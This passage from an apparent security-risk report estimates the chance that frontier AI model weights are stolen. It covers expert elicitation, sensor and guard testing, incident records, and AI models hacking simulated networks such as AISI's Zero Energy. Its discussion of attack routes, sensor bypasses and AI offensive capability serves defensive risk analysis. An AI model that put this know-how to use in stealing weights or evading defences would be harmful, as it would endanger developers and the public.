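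Adding more encryption helps only if the layers can fail separately. The draft requires two encryption devices on each link between sites, which guards against flaws in one supplier's hardware or software. If both devices depend on the same algorithm, a weakness in its mathematics could defeat them together. An analyst who gave each device a 1% chance of failure and multiplied the two probabilities would get 0.01%, but the chance of losing both might be close to 1%.

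## Numbers from expert judgement

Nobody can measure the probability of some events in these models, such as a cipher being broken or a foreign intelligence agency succeeding against a developer's staff. Engineers can test how long it takes to drill through a steel door, but they can't run a comparable test of the agency's attack. Analysts who need a number for such an attack usually ask experts.

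### Why experts supply the numbers on state attacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Even if the leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND cites were counted, there would be far too few cases to calculate how often a given attack succeeds.

Most companies also do not want to share their security incidents, as Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) point out in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*. Fourteen forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident took OpenAI weights. The theft itself could be more likely than that, because a real theft might never be confirmed.

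Whether anyone will attempt a theft is also a matter of judgement. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) describes how a defender can estimate this by modelling the attacker's choice. The defender sets ranges for how much the attacker would gain or lose from each outcome and how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is. A program draws a value from every range, finds the attacker's best option, and repeats this many times. If stealing the weights is the best option in 300 of 1,000 draws, the estimated chance of an attempt is 30%. This method can account for a stronger defence deterring attempts as well as stopping them, but every range is still the defender's opinion.

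### How RAND scored 38 attacks

The best-known expert estimates on weight theft come from a 2024 study for which RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

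RAND asked the experts to score how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. It then showed them tentative results, asked for corrections, and held workshops to discuss the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of scores, so RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

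A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of RAND's scores:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws in machine learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
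| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Amateurs have the lowest score for 28 of the 38 attacks, while the most capable states have the highest score for 20.

These probabilities apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only basic, SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets them. The state's more than 80% chance of exploiting a flaw in machine learning software is therefore not its chance of stealing a frontier model.

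RAND is also inconsistent about which attacker its scores describe. Its explanation of the scores refers to the most capable actor in each class, but the note under the table refers to an arbitrary one. The difference could be large for OC3, which includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

RAND presents the scores as rough and warns that they may be too low, because experts do not know every technique that states use. It disregarded any score that known cases contradicted, such as one that rated an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. This is sensible, but it probably pushes the scores upwards, because one documented success can refute a score of 1, while the failed attempts that might refute a 5 mostly go unrecorded.

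The experts agreed more about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers than about physical break-ins, supply chains, spies and the two strongest classes of attacker. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. The table gives only one score per attack, so a reader cannot tell a unanimous 3 from an even split between 1 and 5.

For RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts a simpler yes-or-no question about whether each attack was feasible. They then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If such a score depends on the share of experts who answer yes, it measures agreement among the experts, not the probability that an attack succeeds. An attack that every expert gave a 55% chance of success could get the top score, because they might all call it feasible.

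The choice of experts also affects the result. In the same study, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical security was necessary or worth its cost, while most from the intelligence community thought it essential for defending against states. Inviting more of one group would have changed the average for the same threat.

### Calculating with bands

RAND mainly uses its scores to sort security measures into levels. It assigns a measure against an attack to the lowest level at which the attackers score above 1 for that attack. A band is precise enough for this, although an attack counts as infeasible under this cut-off even if almost one attempt in five would succeed.

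The score bands are too wide to use in an attack tree. Suppose an attacker can try ten independent attacks, each with a score of 1 in RAND's table. That score could mean a 1% or a 19% chance of success. If each attack has a 19% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 10%.

Multiplying makes the problem worse. If a theft requires three steps that each score 1, its chance could be 0.8% (if each step has a 20% chance) or one in a million (if each has a 1% chance). Adding or averaging the scores does not help, because a 1 and a 2 could represent chances of 19% and 21%, or of 1% and 39%.

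Even exact percentages would not solve this, because RAND asked its experts to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier attacks that a step depends on. Multiplying the answers along a path would therefore count the earlier steps twice. An analyst who wants to multiply needs to ask instead how likely each step is to work if all the previous ones have worked.

### Ranges, rounds and test questions

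Structured elicitation is a more careful way to question experts. One form is the IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the protocol for risks from AI and explains that these four steps are meant to reduce overconfidence.

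An expert might estimate that a criminal group with an employee's password has a 10% chance of reaching the weights, and be 80% confident that the chance is between 2% and 30%. An analyst can run the model with 2% and 30% to see whether the difference matters. If the expert gave only a RAND score of 1, the analyst would not know whether they meant 2% or 19%.

Experts first answer alone, then see and discuss each other's answers, and finally revise their own in private. Answering alone first keeps them from simply adjusting a figure someone else suggested. RAND showed experts tentative scores, which could have led those who had not yet scored an attack themselves to simply adjust the scores they saw.

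Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, weights each expert's estimates by how well that expert answers other questions whose answers only the analysts know. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used it to combine experts' forecasts of food prices.

The method gives each expert two marks. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should, and informativeness measures how narrow those ranges are. Multiplying the two gives the expert's weight, and experts below a cut-off get no weight at all. Here is an invented panel estimating the chance that an attack succeeds:

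| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Final weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 57% | 10% |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 43% | 30% |
| C | 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.003 | 0 | 80% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 40%, and the weighted average is 19%. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true values were usually outside them.

Good test questions about weight theft would be hard to write. An expert might do well on questions about how long a past intrusion went unnoticed, or how often a set of software exploits worked in a laboratory, and still know little about what a state's best hackers can do. People who do know may not be allowed to share what they know.

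### Does structured elicitation improve accuracy?

The evidence favours testing experts, but less strongly than the published figures suggest. Across 45 studies, Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's method with simple averaging and with using only the best expert. Cooke's method scored highest in 27 studies and beat simple averaging in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same test questions that had set the experts' weights. The comparison therefore does not show how well the method predicts anything new.

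The tests are also usually short. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas a panel might answer ten test questions. Ten questions about a single incident would reveal even less, since an expert who misunderstood the incident could get them all wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for test questions related in this way.

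A short test may still be enough to identify a very poor expert, which could be its main benefit. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried Cooke's method on panels of language models instead of people. Simple averaging did well when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable models joined the panel, and there Cooke's method had a clearer advantage.

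Researchers have also used Cooke's method for cyberattacks. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, for example, covers 24 scenarios. But researchers can rarely check such estimates. Holm and colleagues tried to at Baltic Cyber Shield, an exercise in which one team attacked the networks of six others. Before it began, 15 participants estimated the chance that an attacker could run their own code on a target machine in each of eight situations. The researchers compared these estimates with the attacks that followed and found the estimates "fairly inaccurate". Weighting the experts by their expertise probably improved the result, but only one of the eight situations occurred in the exercise, so this is weak evidence.

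General forecasting has a longer record, and subject expertise seems to help less than one might expect. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people who had forecast accurately in the past. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

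Forecasters also make shared mistakes, which averaging their forecasts cannot remove. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of AI hacking skills. Some had not extended the existing trend, and many had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores.

One event is not enough to judge an estimate of a rare attack. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports that in early 2026 a crowd of forecasters gave a 15% chance that a state's AI-enabled cyberattack would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July. One forecaster had said 2%. If no such attack happens, both estimates look reasonable. Over 20 similar questions, 15% would imply about three attacks and 2% most likely none. No such series exists for thefts of frontier model weights.

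### A 2025 panel on AI and cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps attackers. They modelled nine kinds of attack, using RAND's classes of attacker. None was specifically a theft of model weights, but the approach would work for that too.

Their human panel estimated the risk for one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company by an OC3 group. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part. The model had ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI capability, so each expert would have given 50 estimates in each of two rounds. To save time, the researchers skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

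Asking about several levels of AI capability helps the estimates stay useful as models improve. RAND's scores describe only what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked seven attacks, including social engineering, as likely to change very quickly.

The nine experts varied greatly in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert who disagrees with most of the panel should normally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how far each expert did so, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the starting figure for attacks without AI, and seems to have ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

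The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The yearly risk of weight theft depends on the number of attempts, so a similar panel might agree on how strong a developer's defences are and still disagree widely about the risk.

The researchers preserved this disagreement by drawing all the values in each simulated attack from a single expert. Suppose a theft has three steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance of success while another gives each 90%. Multiplying each expert's own values gives the whole theft a 0.1% chance according to the first and 73% according to the second, an average of about 36.5%. Averaging the two experts at each step instead gives 50% per step and 12.5% for the whole theft. That figure summarizes neither view well and hides the fact that one expert thinks the theft will probably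 succeed.

Murray and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because they were all the same model. Newer models may do better, but comparing them with humans cannot show whose estimates are right.

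### Turning "low" and "high" into probabilities

Many assessors rate an attack as "low", "medium" or "high" rather than giving a number, and an analyst converts the word into a probability. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2025), which models attacks on power grids, solar equipment and railways, uses a predefined scale for this conversion where precise data are lacking.

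The scale used to convert ratings into probabilities can matter more than the ratings. A theft with three steps, all rated "medium", has a 12.5% chance of success if "medium" means 50% and a 2.7% chance if it means 30%. The assessor may have had neither figure in mind. A verbal rating also does not show whether it covers one attempt or a whole year, or whether the assessor chose "high" because the attack was likely or because it would be disastrous.

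Severity scores for software flaws raise the same problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates, among other things, how easily an attacker can reach a flaw and whether a user must act first. For flaws with no entry in public databases, Huang, Poskitt and Shar multiply four of these ratings to get a probability of exploitation. With the standard CVSS values, a flaw rated easiest to exploit on all four gets 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.47. The values are meant to produce a severity score, so there is no reason to expect attackers to succeed 47% of the time.

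For a flaw that someone is known to have exploited, the same model uses a probability of 1. The researchers chose this value to be cautious, but the real chance of success against a particular machine can be much lower. In *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, Holm and Rodhe tested exploits on more than a thousand machines that a scanner had flagged as vulnerable. Only 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) worked. EternalBlue, which criminals used in the worldwide 2017 WannaCry attack, worked in 33 of 236 attempts. The tests were automated and left most settings unchanged, so a skilled attacker would probably do better.

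Holm and Rodhe add that many researchers turn CVSS scores into probabilities even though it is largely unknown whether the scores are valid. They cite a study of 34 real break-ins during an exercise, which found no strong link between CVSS-based measures and the time the attackers needed.

RAND's bands avoid part of this problem because RAND told its experts what each score meant. An analyst who has only verbal judgements could at least publish the scale used to convert them to numbers and repeat the calculation with another reasonable scale.

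### The case for using expert numbers

A developer that refuses to estimate these probabilities still makes decisions that depend on them. If it spends its budget on guards instead of laptop security, it is making an assumption about which attack is more likely to succeed. Writing the assumption down as a number lets others challenge it.

Numbers can also show where experts disagree. Suppose one expert thinks a theft has a 6% chance of success and another thinks 0.6%. Their estimates for each step might be:

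| Step | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Reach the weights | 20% | 2% |
| Copy them out | 50% | 50% |

The experts disagree only about the step of reaching the weights, so the developer could hire a team to attempt that step and then update the estimate. If the experts had said "medium" and "low" instead, the developer would not know which step to test. Murray and colleagues publish their figures for this reason, but they recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

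A number can mislead when people repeat it without its conditions. When RAND announced its study, it gave the figures quoted earlier (under 20% for an amateur and over 80% for the most capable state) without mentioning that they assumed an average company with basic security. A reader could easily take them as estimates for a leading AI developer.

Some decisions do not need an exact number. In the earlier egress cap example, lowering the limit from 100 to 10 megabits per second cut the chance that an intruder who reached the weights would steal them from 0.85 to 0.24. This reduces the overall chance of theft by about 72% whether experts put the chance of an intruder reaching the weights at 2% or 30%, so the developer can see how much the cap helps without settling that disagreement. But the remaining chance of theft would be about 0.5% under the lower estimate and 7% under the higher one,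 so a government deciding whether that risk is acceptable would still need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

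## Numbers from tests and incident records

Tests can replace expert opinion wherever testers can repeat part of an attack cheaply and count the results. For example, a developer can open a door 30 times in an afternoon to see how often the alarm sounds. Mock attacks on a whole site are rare because they are expensive. Analysts also have few actual thefts of weights to study, since they can use only the cases that become public.

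### Repeated tests of one component

In an older guide to perimeter alarms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a simple check in which a guard on patrol walks through the protected area to confirm that the alarm works at all. The NRC distinguishes this from measuring the probability of detection, which takes more elaborate testing because the tester has to find out how often the alarm works.

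The training slides *Performance Testing of Interior Detection Systems* apply this to a magnetic switch on a door. The tester opens the door repeatedly and counts how many times the alarm sounds before the door has moved more than 2.5 centimetres.

Suppose the alarm sounds in 30 out of 30 trials. If the true probability of detection were 0.90, a clean record would occur only about 4% of the time (0.90³⁰), and a worse switch would manage it even less often. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true probability is at least about 0.90. For n detections in n trials, the general formula is:

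lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials | Misses | Lower bound on detection (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 59 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 93 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0 | 0.99 |

Supporting a high figure takes many trials, and many more if there is even one miss. A tester who dismisses a miss as a fluke and starts again until a series has no misses will overstate the bound.

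The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Opening one door thirty times in one afternoon reveals little about the other doors, or about the same door after a year of wear.

A sensor test covers only part of detection, because someone also has to assess the alarm correctly. If the sensor passes 59 of 59 trials and the operators judge 30 of 30 alarms correctly, the product of the two lower confidence bounds is about 0.86. Operators who know that a test is under way will probably do better than on an ordinary night after several false alarms.

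### Intruders who know the sensor

These bounds apply only to intruders who behave like the testers. Suppose a motion sensor detects 98% of people who walk down the middle of a corridor but only 60% of those who keep to one wall. A tester who walks down the middle 30 times has a 55% chance of being detected every time, and would then report a detection probability of at least 0.90. But the sensor has only a 0.60 probability of detecting an intruder who knows to keep to that wall. More walks down the middle would make the tester more confident without correcting this error.

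In another guide on perimeter sensors, the NRC assumes that adversaries are "determined and knowledgeable". A tester can allow for this by finding the sensor's least sensitive spot and running the trials there. In the slides on the magnetic switch, the tester also tries to tamper with the switch and bypass it.

The formula does not apply to attempts to bypass a sensor. If a specialist finds a reliable bypass, the probability of detecting anyone who knows it is close to zero, even if the sensor passed 299 ordinary trials. A failure to find one is not proof that none exists, because a more skilled specialist might still succeed. An analyst should therefore enter separate detection probabilities for an uninformed intruder and an informed one, and use the lower figure for states and insiders.

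### Updating an expert's estimate with test results

When test results arrive, an analyst can use Bayesian updating to combine them with an expert's earlier estimate, weighting each by how much evidence it represents.

In the invented data centre, the sensor at the building entrance had a detection probability of 0.7. Suppose that figure came from an expert, and the analyst considers the expert's opinion worth ten trials. It then counts as 7 detections and 3 misses. The developer runs 30 real trials and gets 28 detections and 2 misses. The updated estimate is:

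(7 + 28) ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.875

The analyst starts with a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3, and the trials change these to 35 and 5. Under these distributions, the analyst is 95% sure that the detection probability is above 0.45 before the trials and above 0.78 after them. The new estimate raises P_I, the chance that guards interrupt the thief, from 0.86 to 0.89.

The result depends on how much the analyst trusts the expert:

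| Weight of the expert's 0.7 | After 28 detections in 30 trials | After 280 detections in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 0.875 | 0.926 |
| 100 trials | 0.754 | 0.875 |

With only 30 trials, an analyst who trusts the expert too much will barely learn from the test. More trials reduce this problem, so the method works best for parts that are easy to test many times.

### Timed drills and force-on-force exercises

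The formula for P_I also needs the average response time and its spread, which a developer can measure with timed drills. Suppose guards take 300 seconds on average over ten drills, with a standard deviation of 90 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is then about 236 to 364 seconds, which corresponds to a P_I between 0.94 and 0.72 in the data centre example. Forty drills with the same average and standard deviation would narrow the confidence interval to 271 to 329 seconds. Drills are cheap compared with new barriers, so a developer that has run only ten has good reason to run more before it builds anything.

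Force-on-force exercises test detection, delay and response together. The largest public record comes from US nuclear sites. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers these sites for 2025. The NRC inspects each site every three years, normally with two exercises. Inspectors study the site and rehearse attacks on a mock-up of it. They then design attacks on its potential weaknesses with help from active members of US Special Operations Command.

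A mock attack force carries these out. At a power plant, the attackers try to "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. At the two facilities that process weapons-usable uranium, inspectors also test the defence against theft. One group of guards takes part while another continues to protect the site. These are the results for 2025:

| Result | Meaning | Exercises |
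|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the site's approved strategy effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed some of the equipment they needed to, but not all | 1 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the strategy effectively | 2 |

Bad weather stopped two more exercises, and a lapse in government funding stopped another. The number of ineffective exercises has stayed between zero and two a year since 2018. In 2023, the NRC counted one ineffective exercise out of 35.

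This is a good record for the industry, but it is much weaker evidence about any one site. If a site passes both of its exercises, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of passing is at least 22%. After eight passes in 12 years, that bound would rise only to 69%. The exercises are probably harder than a typical attack because inspectors target weak points, but an attacker stronger than the one the NRC specifies could do better than the mock force.

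Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a "green" finding from the NRC, which means very low security significance, so a reader who saw only the colour would not know that the guards had failed. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise run by the site's operator instead of conducting its own, which would give outsiders fewer and less independent results.

Surprise may also affect the results. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* says that guards at nuclear sites failed one of 23 exercises in 2014, while US airport screeners reportedly failed 95% of checkpoint tests with mock explosives or banned weapons. The airport testers worked undercover, whereas nuclear guards know when an exercise is coming. The magazine notes that the test methods differ, and the jobs differ too, so the comparison does not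 show how much of the gap came from surprise. A developer could measure the effect of surprise on its own guards by running some drills without warning.

### Hired attack teams and the meaning of a failed attack

A red team hired to attack a network can find a route that the developer's analysts left off their map. AI developers do not appear to have published detailed results from such tests on the systems that hold their weights.

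The methods are not standardised either. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, and ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation.

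A successful attack proves that at least one route exists and shows how long each step took and when staff noticed. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the team may have run out of time.

Suppose a network may contain a flaw that a particular team would need eight weeks, on average, to find and exploit. If the time follows the exponential distribution used earlier for containment, a two-week test would miss the flaw 78% of the time. A developer that initially gave the flaw a 50% chance of existing should lower that estimate only to 44% after the team fails. If the test had lasted 24 weeks and failed, the estimate should drop to about 5%. Neither test covers a flaw that only a better team could find.

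In tests with AI models, failure can depend heavily on the attacker's tools and budget. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and directs its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The models themselves had not changed, so their earlier failures were not evidence that the network was secure.

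The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect with token budgets. In its April 2026 tests on simulated company networks, it limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A later version completed one of these simulations, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed an industrial simulation that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

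A report of a failed attack should therefore state who attacked, with what tools, for how long, at what cost and from what starting point. Without these details, an analyst cannot tell which of RAND's attacker classes the result covers.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

AISI spent five months building a tougher simulation, Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

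In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

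| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% on this network, by the same formula as for the door switch. But several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. One of Windows' built-in protections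 was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent software updates.

The absence of defenders matters most for the models of theft described earlier, because the experiment doesn't estimate how often staff would notice such an attack or how soon they would contain it. It does provide an attack time of 15.4 hours. If staff contain intruders after ten days on average, with the same exponential spread, an attack of that length would finish before containment about 94% of the time. If they take five hours on average, the figure falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that staff eventually notice every intruder and that the attacker works at the same speed with defenders present.

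Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. However, it was small and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users.

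GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy but failed most of the challenges in another test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Estimates tied to an attacker's skill and budget

RAND's attacker classes are based on the assumption that skill is expensive. The $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation would pay for 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, at $168 each, on a network like Zero Energy, and none of them would need a skilled person to guide the attack. That price covers only running the model. A real attacker would also have to get into the network, avoid its defenders and obtain a model without safeguards.

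That last obstacle may soon disappear. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, according to AISI figures cited by Haigh, who expects downloadable models with similar hacking skills during 2027. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The estimates for network attacks by amateurs and lone professionals most need revision. RAND's experts gave these attackers low scores in 2024 largely because the attackers lacked skills that a model can now supply. A developer rated SL3 could drop to a lower level without changing its controls, because the level depends on which attackers the controls would stop. Estimates for the strongest states should change less, since those states already had the skills.

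The result from Zero Energy strengthens the case for an egress cap, because a cap that attackers cannot bypass delays an expert for as long as it delays an amateur.

Cheap attacks also make testing cheaper for defenders. A developer could run 59 attacks on a copy of its own network for about $10,000. If all 59 failed, the developer could be 95% confident that the attacking model, with the same tools and budget, succeeds in no more than 5% of runs. That is far more data than one hired team can provide. However, the runs would all miss routes that the model overlooks, so human teams would still be useful for finding them.

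### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Incident records show how real attackers behave against real defenders, which no simulation fully reproduces. The security company Mandiant, part of Google, publishes yearly figures from its investigations. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises the figures for 2025, based on more than 500,000 hours of work:

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
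| Median time before discovery, all intrusions | 11 days (previous report) | 14 days |
| Median time before discovery, espionage | – | 122 days |
| Intrusions the victim was first to detect | 43% (2024) | 52% |
| Median time before one criminal group hands access to another | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |

For weight theft, 122 days is the more relevant median, because a state that wants the weights would behave like a spy rather than a criminal demanding a ransom. Copying the hypothetical 2-terabyte file at 1 megabit per second takes 185 days. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution, the thief has about a 0.01% chance of finishing before discovery with a median of 14 days, and about a 35% chance with a median of 122 days.

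The 22-second figure shows how quickly a second group can take over an intrusion that seemed minor. For the step between an employee's laptop and the weights, an analyst would instead want the time an intruder needs to spread from the first machine to others. The hand-off may involve no spreading at all, because criminals now often install the second group's tools during the initial break-in. A developer could better estimate the spreading time by hiring a team to attack its own network and timing them.

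These records include only intrusions that someone discovered. Suppose 100 intrusions occur, 60 are eventually discovered, and half of those are discovered within 14 days. The published median would be 14 days, but staff would have found only 30 of the 100 intrusions by then. The 52% also leaves out intrusions that nobody detected.

Missing logs can also make discovered intrusions look shorter than they were. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days in companies that kept their logs for 90 days. Investigators may then be unable to tell when the intruder arrived.

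The mix of cases also changes from year to year. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to more long-hidden intrusions among its cases, so the rise does not show that defenders became slower at finding the same kind of attack. Mandiant's clients are also organisations that called in outside investigators, and their defences and attackers may differ from those of AI developers.

The figures may be out of date for attacks that use AI. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and the models that solved Zero Energy came later.

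### The record of weight thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025, but noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. The finding on thefts predates the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which forecasters thought unlikely to end in a confirmed theft.

A record of zero thefts still sets an upper limit on how often they happen. Take an invented record of five companies over three years, or 15 company-years. If thefts occur independently at a constant rate r per company per year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−15r). This falls to 5% when:

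r = −ln(0.05) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.20

At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.2 thefts per company per year. That is an average of one theft a year across the five companies, so the clean record is only weak evidence that their weights are well protected.

Thefts that never became public weaken the upper bound further. If only half of all thefts became public, the bound would double to 0.4 per company per year, and if only one in five did, it would be 1.0. Nobody knows the true share, but most of the top-tier state attacks known to RAND's experts never became public.

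The upper bound also depends on what counts as theft. Adding one irreversible leak of the kind RAND counts to the invented record would raise the bound from 0.20 to 0.32, and adding two would raise it to 0.42. An analyst who wants the rate of break-ins by outsiders might reasonably exclude a leak by someone who had permission to download the model, but one interested in all the ways a developer can lose control of its weights should include it.

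The record can still help to choose between estimates. If one expert puts the rate at 1% a year and another at 10%, the chance of 15 clean company-years is 86% under the first estimate and 22% under the second. The record therefore favours the first by about four to one, assuming every theft would have become public. If only one in five would have, the ratio falls to about 1.3 to one, which gives little reason to prefer either.

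Waiting for more years of data would improve these numbers only slowly, and the older data will become less relevant as attackers and defences change. Companies could learn faster by pooling records of intrusions that did not reach the weights. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among their priorities for AI security.

Suppose several developers together recorded 200 intrusions, of which ten reached a research server and none reached the weights. The estimated chance of getting from the first machine to a research server would be 5%. For the next step, from the server to the weights, all ten attempts failed, so the upper bound on the chance of success would be 26%. That range is wide, but it is based on real attacks, and each new intrusion that reached a research server would narrow it.

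## Security culture, insiders and access control

Drills, red-team tests and incident records give usable estimates of how well doors, guards and software work, but much weaker estimates of how insiders will behave. Nobody can run repeated trials to measure how often an engineer would refuse a bribe or report a colleague who was copying files.

### What culture questionnaires measure

Security culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine whether staff follow and support security measures. The nuclear industry has the most developed way of assessing it. *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (IAEA, 2017) breaks culture down into observable indicators covering management systems and the behaviour of leaders and staff. Employees fill in a survey, and assessors compare the answers with interviews, documents and observations of daily work,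 because the survey alone records only what people say. For example, if 90% of staff say they would challenge a stranger without a badge, the site can test this by sending in strangers without badges and counting how often staff challenge them.

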